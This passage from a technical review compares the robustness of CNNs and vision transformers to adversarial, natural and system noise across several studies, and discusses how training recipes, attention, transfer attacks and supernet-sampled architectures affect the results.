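In the same experiment, the share of clean accuracy that the CNNs kept on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C fell from 0.50 to between 0.04 and 0.06 under the new recipes. Brightness changes make up one-fifteenth of ImageNet-C, so a network that kept its full accuracy on those and failed on everything else would score about 0.07, higher than the CNNs did under any of the three new recipes. Scores this low are hard to believe for networks with clean accuracies around 80%, and they may result from how the evaluation prepared the images. The adversarial result also calls for some caution until someone repeats it, though Hesse and colleagues checked their adversarial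 measure against AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions.

### The leading networks for each kind of noise

Tang and colleagues list the five most robust networks for each kind of noise. These are the names that lead the lists:

| Noise | Leading networks |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | ViTAE, ViT, DeiT |
| Natural (most datasets) | ResNeXt, WideResNet, ResNet |
| System | EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201 |

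The adversarial list is less varied than it looks because DeiT is essentially the ViT design in several sizes. "DeiT" originally referred to a way of training ViTs with less data, so most of the distinction disappears when both networks use the aligned recipe. ViTAE differs more because it runs convolutions alongside its attention layers.

The architectures that do best on natural noise are all close relatives of ResNet. ResNeXt splits the convolution in each block into parallel groups, and WideResNet gives each block more channels (filters). Their lead comes partly, but not entirely, from clean accuracy, which feeds into most of the natural-noise scores. If RobustART's ImageNet-C scores are plain accuracies, as seems likely, ResNet-50 keeps 54% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images and ViT-B/16 keeps 45%. With the recipe tuned for transformers, however, the ViT keeps 55%, so the ranking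 on corruptions holds only for the aligned recipe. Among the size-matched networks of Hesse and colleagues, whose recipes were not aligned, transformers kept 69% of their accuracy and CNNs kept 62%.

DenseNet and EfficientNet, the architectures most robust to system noise, are also CNNs, but from other families. DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, and EfficientNet increases depth, width and input size together. Neither was designed to handle differences between image decoders, so their robustness to system noise needs a separate explanation.

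### The scale of the adversarial differences

On adversarial noise, the families differ widely in relative terms. At the smallest budgets, WCAR is 22.3% for ViT-B/16, 19.9% for Mixer-B/16 and 9.6% for WRN-101-2, a 101-layer WideResNet with twice the usual number of channels inside each block. The WideResNet has more weights than the ViT, so size does not explain the ViT's lead. The ViT and the Mixer also lead on robust accuracy, at 14.8% and 12.4%. The WideResNet's robust accuracy could not exceed 9.6% even if it classified every clean image correctly.

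All these networks are fragile in absolute terms. ViT-B/16 correctly classifies about 33,350 validation images without an attack. It still classifies roughly 7,400 of them correctly under every attack at the smallest budgets, about 20 at the middle budgets and none at the largest.

The networks thus differ only under changes too small for an ordinary image file to store reliably. Such files store whole brightness levels, so rounding removes any change of less than half a level. An attacker limited to 0.5/255 would have to feed numbers directly into the network to be sure of preserving the attack. None of these 49 networks would be safe to deploy against an attacker, so RobustART's adversarial ranking is useful only as evidence about how architecture affects sensitivity to tiny changes.

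### Size within a family

Tang and colleagues found that within most architecture families, larger networks were more robust. The exceptions were lightweight designs, notably EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, where adding capacity did not reliably improve robustness.

Individual results from Hesse and colleagues show a similar contrast. The networks below were all trained with the 100-epoch A3 recipe, and the scores are again accuracy under FGSM and PGD divided by clean accuracy.

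| Network | Weights (millions) | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 0.27 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 8 | 0.11 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 | 0.22 |

ResNet's score improves with size. EfficientNet's drops slightly from B0 to B2, even though B2 has nearly twice as many weights, and then rises at a larger size. Six networks are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the exception RobustART reports for EfficientNet also occurs under a different training recipe.

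Transformers also seem to gain less from size. *Patch-Fool* (2022), a study of attacks on ViTs, found that the number of weights mattered less for networks with global attention than for those built on convolution or local attention. Size also stops helping early in Swin, a transformer with local attention. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), robust accuracy at one small attack budget rose from 33.5% for Swin-T (28 million weights) to 40.0% for Swin-S (50 million), then fell slightly to 38.8% for Swin-B and 38.7% for Swin-L, the largest.

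Model size is a poor guide to adversarial robustness across families. Hesse and colleagues ranked 326 published models by number of weights and by each kind of robustness, then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation with size was 0.18 for adversarial robustness and 0.44 for robustness to corruption. Size could still have a clear effect within a family, because differences in design and training between families can hide it.

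WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 are both large CNNs with similar numbers of weights and similar clean accuracy under the aligned recipe, but they differ in adversarial robustness. Tang and colleagues measured a WCAR of 9.6% for WRN-101-2 and 4.1% for RepVGG-B3, which means that more than twice as many of WRN-101-2's correct predictions survive the attacks.

The two CNNs are built very differently. The WideResNet has ResNet's shortcuts around each group of layers. RepVGG uses parallel paths only during training, when each layer adds together a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution and, where the sizes match, a copy of its input. Engineers then merge these into one 3 × 3 convolution that gives the same result, which leaves a plain chain of layers that runs fast. Merging therefore cannot by itself cause the lower robustness. RepVGG-B3 also has far fewer layers, each of them wide. The comparison rules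 out size and clean accuracy as explanations, but any of these design differences might matter.

### Why Swin behaves more like a CNN

Swin is a transformer, but under the aligned recipe its robustness falls between that of the plain ViTs and that of the CNNs. This may be because its early layers attend only locally, whereas a plain ViT's attention spans the whole image from the first layer. Swin divides a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 grid of patches, each 4 × 4 pixels, and restricts attention to windows of 7 × 7 patches. In the first layer, a patch can draw information only from a square of 28 × 28 pixels. The next layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders.

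Swin merges neighbouring patches between stages, shrinking the grid from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7. One window covers the whole picture only in the last stage, which has 2 of the 12 layers in Swin-T, the smallest version. ResNet similarly applies small local operations to a fine grid that shrinks to 7 × 7. Tang and colleagues conjecture that this locality makes Swin resemble a CNN, but they did not test the idea by changing only the attention.

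Other measurements also find Swin less robust than DeiT and ViT. *Patch-Fool* tests models under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.001, which is about half of RobustART's smallest if pixel values run from 0 to 1. DeiT-S's robust accuracy is 18.7 points above ResNet-50's and 14.9 points above Swin-T's, so Swin-T is only 3.8 points above the ResNet. Among the larger networks, DeiT-B leads ResNet-152 by 10.1 points and Swin-B by 5.0, which puts Swin-B about halfway between the two. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* also attributes Swin's weakness to its windowed attention, after finding that the robust accuracy of all four Swin sizes fell below 0.5% at its largest budget. The ViTs in the same comparison kept 3% to 4%, but they were trained with a special method that favours stable solutions, so part of that gap comes from training.

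*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes a mechanism for the harm. Attention works partly by giving little weight to patches that don't matter. If a window contains only background, attention can select only from the patches inside it and may pass on useless ones. Global attention can select from the whole image.

There is some evidence against the conjecture, at least in its simplest form. ViTAE contains convolutions, which are as local as Swin's windows, yet it is among the most robust models to adversarial noise. Adding local operations therefore does not always reduce robustness. Robustness may depend on whether a network also has global attention, as ViTAE does.

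Windows can even help against a different attack, the adversarial patch, which changes one small region of the picture as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest alone. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that CNNs withstood such patches better than ViTs. It suggests that a single patch can draw a ViT's attention across the entire picture, whereas Swin's windows and stages limit how far the damage spreads. This is also a conjecture, but it fits the way attention spreads information. A design that spreads information quickly may resist many tiny changes better but a single large one worse.

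A direct test would be to train two versions of Swin with the same patches, stages and recipe, one with windowed attention and one with global attention. In all of these comparisons, Swin and the ViTs differ in at least one way besides the type of attention.

### How attacks transfer between families

A transfer attack succeeds when images computed to fool one network, the source, also fool another, the target. Success suggests that the two networks share weaknesses, so researchers can use transfer attacks to check which architectures resemble each other. Tang and colleagues found that success depends on the families of both the source and the target, and reported that Swin resisted transferred attacks better than other ViTs.

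The most thorough map of these resemblances comes from Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 published ImageNet networks, all with clean accuracies between 79% and 83%, and attacked each with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. For networks $A$ and $B$, let $X$ be the images that both classify correctly, and let $x_A$ be the version of $x$ computed to fool $A$. Their measure is the logarithm of

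$$S(A,B) = \frac{100}{2|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(A(x_B)\neq y\big)+\mathbf{1}\big(B(x_A)\neq y\big)\Big]$$

which is the percentage of attacks that transfer, averaged over both directions. When they grouped the networks by this measure, the result only partly followed the usual family names:

- DeiT-S, DeiT-B and ViT-S/16 fell into one group, together with two networks made of fully connected layers.
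- Swin-T joined ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, along with several transformers that also work in stages.
- ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and Wide ResNet-50 formed a group with other CNNs of the ResNet type.
- ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, landed among assorted CNNs.

Swin's place supports the view that it differs from a plain ViT, but its closeness to ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, complicates the explanation based on local attention. Both models have a first layer that cuts the picture into 4 × 4 patches, a grid that shrinks in stages, and the same types of normalisation and activation (the simple functions between layers). Hwang and colleagues also found that the basic type of architecture contributed most to similarity, and that the design of the input layer mattered about as much as the choice of normalisation or activation. Small patches and shrinking grids might therefore account for some of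 what Tang and colleagues attribute to local attention.

Hwang and colleagues then held the architecture fixed and varied the training. Converting their logarithms back into percentages gives these typical rates of transfer:

| Difference between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training techniques, such as augmentation | 26% | 31% |

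The rate averaged about 15% across pairs of the 69 architectures. Changing the training techniques thus removes most of the similarity, and changing the architecture removes more. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of architecture because the 69 networks also differ in training, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge.

Newer results contradict the report that Swin resists transferred attacks unusually well. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) gives success rates for several attacks that alter the picture, for example by resizing or mixing it, while computing the gradient. With ResNet-18 as the source, these percentages of adversarial images fooled each target:

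| Attack | ResNet-101 | ViT-B | PiT-B | Visformer-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 61.7 | 30.4 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 56.9 |
| SIM | 59.6 | 24.6 | 35.7 | 49.0 | 53.3 |
| Admix | 69.9 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| MaskBlock | 48.8 | 18.6 | 25.3 | 38.4 | 43.7 |

Swin-T is about twice as easy to fool as ViT-B and nearly as easy as ResNet-101, a close relative of the source ResNet. PiT, a ViT whose grid shrinks in stages while its attention stays global, and Visformer, which mixes convolution with attention, fall in between. Designs with more features of a CNN are thus more vulnerable to a ResNet's attacks, and PiT's position suggests that a shrinking grid has an effect even without windows. These networks did not share a training recipe, so training may explain part of the pattern. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found a similar order with targeted attacks, which must produce one particular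 wrong label. ViT-B/16 and PiT-B resisted them much better than Visformer did, and the paper leaves this result for future study.

Transfer also differs by direction, which is hidden when a measure averages the two directions. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks computed on Inception-v3, an older CNN, fooled ViT-B/16 much less often than attacks computed on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3. Attacks from ViT-B/16 and Swin-T also worked better than attacks from CNNs against MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, two networks of fully connected layers. This agrees with the groups found by Hwang and colleagues, where such networks were next to the transformers.

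Attacks can transfer poorly between architecture families and still transfer well within one. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer success rates of 91% to 93% between different ViTs and 72% to 82% between different CNNs. An attacker who knows the target is a ViT would do best to craft the attack on another ViT, so poor transfer from CNNs offers little protection. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks crafted on adversarially trained models transferred better than those crafted on ordinarily trained ones, both within each family and between CNNs and ViTs in both directions.

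## Why studies disagree about CNNs and transformers

Transformers are more robust to adversarial noise and CNNs to natural noise when both are trained with RobustART's aligned recipe. Other researchers who compared the two families in 2021 and 2022 got almost every other combination of results. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how they trained the transformers, which CNNs they chose for comparison, and which attacks and images they used for testing.

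### The claims of 2021 and 2022

According to a summary by Tang and colleagues, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood et al., 2021) found individual ViTs just as vulnerable as CNNs to white-box attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao et al.) reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that convolutions can make a network less robust and that moving towards a transformer design helps. On natural noise, *Vision Transformers Are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) found that ViTs handle corruption and unfamiliar kinds of picture better than CNNs do.

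Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons were unfair. By default, Shao and colleagues compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million, and the two networks also had different training recipes. Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million weights, and trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K. The two networks reached clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. The conclusions were nearly the reverse of RobustART's. Transformers had no real advantage on adversarial noise but a large one on natural noise, which Bai and colleagues credited to self-attention.

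Two members of that team then helped challenge the idea that attention explains transformers' robustness. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) redesigned ResNets without adding attention, and the new networks matched or beat DeiT-S on natural noise. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared 13 published networks as they were and found no clear winner.

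| Study | Networks | Training | Tests | More robust family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 49, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 100 epochs, light augmentation | Nine attacks, natural and system noise | Transformers on attacks, CNNs on the rest |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50, DeiT-S | 100 or 300 epochs, several recipes | Pixel and patch attacks, natural noise | Neither on attacks, transformers on natural noise |
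| Wang and colleagues | Redesigned ResNets, DeiT-S | 300 epochs, DeiT's recipe for all | Natural noise only | CNNs, after the redesign |
| Pinto and colleagues | BiT, ConvNeXt, ViT, Swin | Each network's own recipe, mostly with ImageNet-21K | Natural noise only | Neither |

BiT is a family of enlarged ResNets, and ConvNeXt is a newer CNN that borrows many design details from transformers.

### One transformer under two recipes

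Tang and colleagues trained two versions of ViT-B/16, one with the aligned recipe and one with the recipe tuned for transformers. Their scores differ on every kind of noise. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Measure | Aligned recipe | Tuned recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.7% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-C score | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| ImageNet-O (AUPR) | 18.5% | 20.9% |
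| ImageNet-P (negative flip probability) | −0.099 | −0.066 |
| System noise (negative standard deviation) | −0.652 | −0.409 |
| WCAR, small budgets | 22.3% | 18.7% |

The tuned recipe improves every measure except WCAR. The tuned ViT ties with ResNet-50 on corrupted images, and the two have similar clean accuracy, so a difference in general ability does not distort the comparison. The ViT's WCAR falls but is still almost twice that of WRN-101-2 trained with the aligned recipe. The change of recipe therefore removes the ViT's deficit on corrupted images but not its lead on adversarial noise.

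Tang and colleagues attribute the conflict between earlier studies to differences in data augmentation. Augmentation mostly lowers adversarial robustness and raises robustness to natural noise, so researchers who use heavy augmentation only for the ViTs will underestimate their robustness to attacks and overestimate their robustness to natural noise.

The tie with ResNet-50 is not quite fair either, because only the ViT got a better training recipe. Adding the augmentation method AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of a picture, raised ResNet-50 to 44.3. But even the tuned ViT seems to perform well below what its architecture can achieve. DeiT-B, essentially the same network, reached 81.8% clean accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K alone. With the aligned recipe, ViT-B/16 scores about 15 points lower.

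### Opposite results on corrupted images

Tang et al. and Bai et al. both claim to have aligned the training of CNNs and transformers, but they did so in opposite directions. In RobustART, Tang et al. trained transformers with the light augmentation usual for ResNets. Bai et al. trained both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with three stronger augmentation methods, because DeiT-S overfits without them. These were RandAugment, which applies random distortions, Mixup, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

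Bai and colleagues report an "mCE" of 57.9 for their standard ResNet-50. This is far below the original figure for that network, probably because, like RobustART's scores, it is not divided by AlexNet's errors. If so, it converts to 42.1% of corrupted images classified correctly, within a point of RobustART's 41.4%.

The two studies agree about the CNN but not about the transformer. RobustART's ViT-B/16 scores 30.0 under the aligned recipe, while DeiT-S, a much smaller network of the same design, gets 52.0% of corrupted images right in the other study. Training is the most likely reason for such a large difference.

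Unequal augmentation can't explain DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50, because the lead remained after Bai and colleagues tuned the ResNet's training recipe. Copying the whole DeiT recipe cut the ResNet's error on corrupted images only from 57.9% to 55.6%. They then changed one part at a time. A cosine schedule helped slightly, AdamW made the ResNet worse, and the best combination, SGD with RandAugment and Mixup, reduced the error to 52.3%. They chose this combination by its results on the test sets, which favours the ResNet, but DeiT-S still had a lower error of 48.0%.

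The next table gives the share of clean accuracy that each network keeps on corrupted images, with all the published ImageNet-C figures treated as plain errors or accuracies.

| Training | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| RobustART's aligned recipe | ResNet-50: 54% | ViT-B/16: 45% |
| 100 epochs, DeiT's recipe for both | ResNet-50: 58% | DeiT-S: 68% |
| 100 epochs, best recipe found for the ResNet | ResNet-50: 63% | DeiT-S: 68% |
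| 300 epochs, DeiT's recipe for both | ResNet-50: 62% | DeiT-S: 72% |
| 300 epochs, DeiT's recipe, redesigned CNN | Modified ResNet: 75% | DeiT-S: 72% |

The second and third rows come from Bai and colleagues and the last two from Wang and colleagues.

If architecture and training had separate effects that simply added up, the gap between two architectures would be the same under every recipe. Let $R(a,t)$ be the accuracy of architecture $a$ on corrupted images after training with recipe $t$. The gap is

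$$G(t) = R(\text{transformer},t) - R(\text{CNN},t)$$

which comes to $30.0-41.4=-11.4$ points under RobustART's aligned recipe and $52.0-44.4=+7.6$ points when both networks use DeiT's. Part of the change may come from the transformers' different sizes, but it is too large to dismiss. The question of which family copes better with corruption has no answer until someone names a recipe.

### Is attention responsible?

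Bai and colleagues supported their claim about attention with two experiments. The first used distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". A ResNet-50 student with a DeiT-S teacher had an error of 54.2% on corrupted images, compared with 48.0% for the teacher. When the roles were reversed, the DeiT-S student had an error of 49.3%, compared with 55.6% for its ResNet-50 teacher. Robustness evidently depended more on the student's architecture than on what it learned from the teacher.

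The second experiment tested a hybrid that feeds the output of a late block of ResNet-18 into a small DeiT. The hybrid, which has about 21 million weights, beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, whose pictures keep an object's shape but replace its texture. It still scored lower than DeiT-S.

Both experiments show that architecture matters, but neither isolates attention. Transformers also have a different input layer from ResNets, fewer normalisation layers (which rescale responses) and fewer activation functions. Wang and colleagues added these features to CNNs one at a time. They trained every network of this size with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S. They started with ResNets that used depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter processes a single channel. These ResNets had about the same clean accuracy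 as DeiT-S but were less robust to corruption.

The first change cut the picture into separate patches at the input, as a ViT does. Patches of 4 × 4 pixels, the size that Swin uses, did not help and slightly raised the corruption error in three of four designs. Patches of 16 × 16 lowered it in all four, but also reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. The second change enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to as much as 13 × 13, to imitate attention's wide reach, and the benefit levelled off at the larger sizes. The third change left only one normalisation layer and one activation function in each block.

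The figures below are for the design that improved most.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8% | 41.9% |
| CNN before the changes | 79.7% | 47.9% | 42.9% |
| With 16 × 16 patches only | 77.9% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| With fewer normalisation and activation layers only | 80.5% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| With all three changes | 79.2% | 40.9% | 48.7% |

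ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The CNN with all three changes also beat DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet and sketches, although its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

Clean accuracy did not reliably predict which changes would improve robustness. A stack of small convolutions at the input gave the same CNN better clean accuracy than 16 × 16 patches (79.1% against 77.9%) but a higher corruption error (48.4% against 43.9%). The position of the remaining layers also mattered, since keeping the wrong activation function in each block cut clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%.

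Wang and colleagues selected these changes on the same benchmarks that they used for the final comparison, so the results may somewhat overstate the CNNs' lead. But results varied little across random seeds, and all four designs beat DeiT-S on all four benchmarks after the changes. This shows that a network doesn't need attention to be as robust to natural noise as DeiT-S. The evidence is weaker for larger networks, because Wang and colleagues trained their larger CNNs with ConvNeXt's recipe, and these CNNs' lead over DeiT-B may come partly from that training.

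Some researchers had suggested that transformers learn more robust features because attention can use the whole picture at once. Pinto and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph. During training, either part was enough to determine which of two labels was correct. They then randomised one part at a time in the test pictures. In all 13 networks, randomising the digit reduced accuracy to between 48% and 53%, about the level of guessing, while randomising the photograph left it above 95%. The transformers, like the CNNs, relied almost entirely on the digit, the simpler part, even though attention could use both.

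Attention did not reliably reduce dependence on texture either. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, ViT-L/16 predicted the shape's class most often, in 47% of cases. But ViT-B/16 did so no more often than ConvNeXt-B, a CNN (both 31%), and Swin-B, also a transformer, did so less often (27%).

### Disagreement about attacks

The studies disagree less about adversarial noise than they appear to. Bai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ordinarily trained networks with a budget of 0.001, about half the smallest budget in RobustART. DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 17.8%, so the transformer led, as it does in RobustART. At a budget of 4/255, both scored zero. Bai and colleagues based their claim that the two are equally robust on adversarially trained versions, where a smoother activation function in the ResNet closed the gap. Any test with a budget large enough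 to break every ordinarily trained network should also show the two families to be equally vulnerable.

The ranking can also change with the attack and its strength, so two studies can test the same trained networks and disagree about which is more robust. Tang and colleagues found ViTs more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM, a much weaker attack. Under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, DeiTs were more robust than ResNeXts at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

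Training seems to account for the whole difference between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on adversarial patches, although a comparison using ResNet-50's standard recipe would suggest that attention protects against them. Bai and colleagues tested both models with an attack that places four textured patches on an image, covering at most 10% of it. With its standard recipe, ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of the attacked images correctly, against 47.7% for DeiT-S. Adding CutMix to the ResNet's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding both CutMix and RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. The ResNet kept its lead when the attack used ten patches. CutMix pastes rectangles from other images into training images, which probably teaches a network to cope with patches.

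### What makes a comparison fair

Even when every network is trained with the same recipe, the choice of recipe can favour some architectures over others. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, AdamW lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by a percentage point, while transformers fail to train with the SGD that suits ResNets. RobustART uses light augmentation, which favours networks that need little of it. Its results show how architectures compare with little help from training, but they are less informative about transformers trained with their usual recipes.

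Pinto and colleagues make a similar objection to the study by Bai and colleagues, whose 100-epoch schedule held DeiT-S below its usual performance. The objection is sound, but DeiT-S still did better after 300 epochs, with a corruption error of 42.8%, against 45.8% for a ResNet-101 with twice as many weights and about the same clean accuracy. Their stronger objection is that ResNet is an old design, so beating it doesn't show that transformers are more robust than CNNs in general.

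Pinto and colleagues therefore compared networks that were each trained with the best recipe for that network. These are their results for three networks of nearly equal size, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | 85.5% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 84.7% | 59.6% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
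| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 78.0% | 43.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

This kind of comparison helps someone choose a network to download, but it is less useful for explaining why one network is better, because every row combines an architecture with a different training recipe. The comparison also depends on having found the best recipe for each architecture. The ViT-B/16 in the table has a lower clean accuracy than DeiT-B reached without extra data, so its low scores partly reflect poor published weights. Pinto and colleagues left out DeiT because Swin outperformed it.

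Even how the test images are resized and cropped can change the result. Pinto and colleagues first prepared the images in the same way for every network, then repeated the tests with the settings recommended for each one. The largest BiT rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A, almost level with Swin-L, the best transformer on that dataset, while the other families barely changed. The uniform procedure had put BiT, a family of CNNs, at a serious disadvantage.

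The choice of score has a similar effect on ImageNet-O. When the task is to pick out the unfamiliar pictures, the smallest BiT has an AUPR of 23.3% and ViT-L/16 has one of 64.6%, a gap of 41 points. The gap shrinks to 8 points (90.2% and 97.9%) if the same outputs are used to pick out the ordinary pictures instead. Pinto and colleagues prefer the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the network rates a random unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a random ordinary one. The two networks' AUROCs are 65.2% and 90.6% whichever group the task is to find. But the networks in their study were pre-trained on the collection from which ImageNet-O comes. ConvNeXt-B's AUROC was 85.7% with that pre-training and only 62.6% without it.

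Researchers could compare architectures more strictly by giving each one the same training images, computation and number of attempts at finding a good training recipe, and by choosing the recipe on images held out from the final test. Bai and colleagues came closest to this for ResNet-50, but they chose its recipe on the test sets.

### Which differences survive

The largest and newest of these comparisons is the 2025 study by Hesse and colleagues. For each question, they averaged only over networks available in every version being compared. Their transformers did better than CNNs of matched size on both corrupted images and adversarial attacks, and the corruption results are close to those for DeiT-S and a well-trained ResNet-50. However, the networks did not share a training recipe, so these averages describe downloadable models better than they describe the effects of convolution or attention.

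Hesse and colleagues also show that the starting point of training matters. Networks that began with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, improved on most of the paper's measures if all their weights were then trained on ImageNet. If only the final layer was trained, they did worse on most measures than ordinary supervised networks. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K made both CNNs and transformers more robust to corruption but made transformers less robust to attacks.

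The most widely supported finding on adversarial noise is that transformers are more robust than CNNs at very small perturbation budgets. This held under RobustART's shared training recipe, in Bai and colleagues' comparison of equally accurate networks, and among the published models. But it may not hold under every recipe, since CNNs trained with the A1, A2 and A3 recipes scored well above the transformers' average in Hesse and colleagues' tests. A fair test would have to train transformers with those recipes too.

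DeiT is still more robust to natural noise than the classic ResNet when both have strong augmentation, equal training time and no extra data, but this advantage does not hold for transformers over CNNs in general. When Pinto and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, with Swin-B, a transformer, both trained on ImageNet-1K alone, ConvNeXt-B scored 4.5 points higher on ImageNet-R, 5.7 on sketches and 1.4 on ImageNet-A, though they caution against drawing conclusions from so few networks. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that large input patches, wide filters and fewer normalisation and activation layers are the features that matter. They did not test their redesigned CNNs against attacks, so it is unknown whether the same features would also close the gap on adversarial noise.

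## Searched architectures and the effect of individual design choices

A ResNet and a transformer differ in so many ways that it is hard to trace a gap in robustness to any single feature. This is easier with the roughly 1,200 networks that Tang and colleagues sampled from supernets, because those networks can differ in one feature at a time. Other researchers attacked every network in a smaller search space, but they used tiny images.

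### How a supernet is trained and divided

Tang and colleagues used a method that Yu, Jin and colleagues (2020) designed in *BigNAS*. The supernet is the largest network in the search space. Narrower networks keep only the first channels of each of its layers, and shallower ones keep only the first layers of each stage, which is a run of layers that work on a grid of the same size. The middle of a 5 × 5 filter serves as the 3 × 3 filter. Input size needs no separate weights, since a filter can slide across a picture of any size. Together, these choices give more than a trillion networks in Yu and colleagues' search space.

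Each training step has four parts:

1. Crop every picture in the batch to 224 × 224 pixels and resize the crop to the input sizes in use, which range from 192 to 320.
2. Run the largest network and compare its output with the correct labels.
3. Run the smallest network and two random ones, and compare their outputs with the largest network's output instead of the labels.
4. Add up the gradients from all four networks and update the shared weights once.

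Leaving out label smoothing, the loss for one picture with label $y$ is

$$L = -\log p^{\max}_y \;-\; \sum_{s}\sum_{c=1}^{1000} p^{\max}_c \log p^{s}_c$$

where $p^{\max}$ holds the largest network's probabilities and $s$ runs over the three smaller networks. The second term is a form of distillation. Including the largest and smallest networks in every step is meant to pull up everything in between.

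Yu and colleagues found that large networks began to overfit while small ones were still improving. They therefore applied weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) only to the largest network, and stopped lowering the learning rate once it reached 5% of its starting value.

Batch normalisation layers rescale activations using a stored mean and variance, which differ between subnetworks. Before using a subnetwork, the engineer therefore re-estimates these values by running some images through it, without changing the weights.

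### RobustART's two experiments

Tang and colleagues trained one supernet based on MobileNetV3 and two based on ResNet, one with basic blocks and one with the bottleneck blocks of deeper ResNets. They trained for 100 epochs with SGD and the light augmentation of the aligned recipe, sampling four subnetworks per batch.

For the first experiment, they drew 200 subnetworks at random from each supernet, 600 in total, and compared robustness with size. For the second, they varied input size, filter size (also called kernel size), depth, or expand ratio while holding the other three fixed. Expand ratio sets how much a block widens its channels internally. They used 50 subnetworks per factor from each of three supernets, for another 600.

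Because all 1,200 are random samples, the results show how robustness varies across a search space but not how much a search for robust networks could gain. These are the directions that Tang and colleagues report:

| Change | Adversarial noise | Natural noise | System noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More robust, except MobileNetV3 | More robust | No apparent effect |
| Deeper last stage | More robust | Not reported | Not reported |
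| Larger filters in total | More robust | Unclear | Unclear |
| Larger input | Less robust | Unclear | Unclear |

Robustness had no clear relationship with the depth of the other stages, the depth of the whole network, or the filter size of any single stage. Tang and colleagues report no finding for the expand ratio.

Deepening a stage or enlarging its filters also adds weights (a 5 × 5 filter has 2.8 times as many as a 3 × 3 filter), so both results in the ResNets could be due to network size. The MobileNetV3 results are a partial check on this. Larger MobileNetV3 subnetworks were not reliably more robust to attacks, but those with a deeper last stage were, which suggests that the position of the added layers matters. One possible reason is that a deeper last stage and larger filters both help the network combine information from distant parts of the picture. The last stage works on the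 coarsest grid, where even a small filter covers a large part of the picture, and larger filters cover more of it at any stage. This explanation would fit the advantage of global attention over windowed attention at small budgets, but Tang and colleagues did not test it.

Network size affected robustness to system noise differently here than in human-designed networks, where larger members of most families were also more robust. Supernet training may explain the difference. If Tang and colleagues resized images as Yu and colleagues did, every subnetwork's weights were trained on images resized by several different amounts, so extra size may have improved robustness less.

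It is also unclear how strictly the second experiment isolated the effect of input size. Each network has a single input size, and Yu and colleagues used only ten sizes. Fifty subnetworks that differ only in input size would need fifty sizes, so Tang and colleagues either used a much finer range or let something else vary.

### Why a larger input might weaken a network

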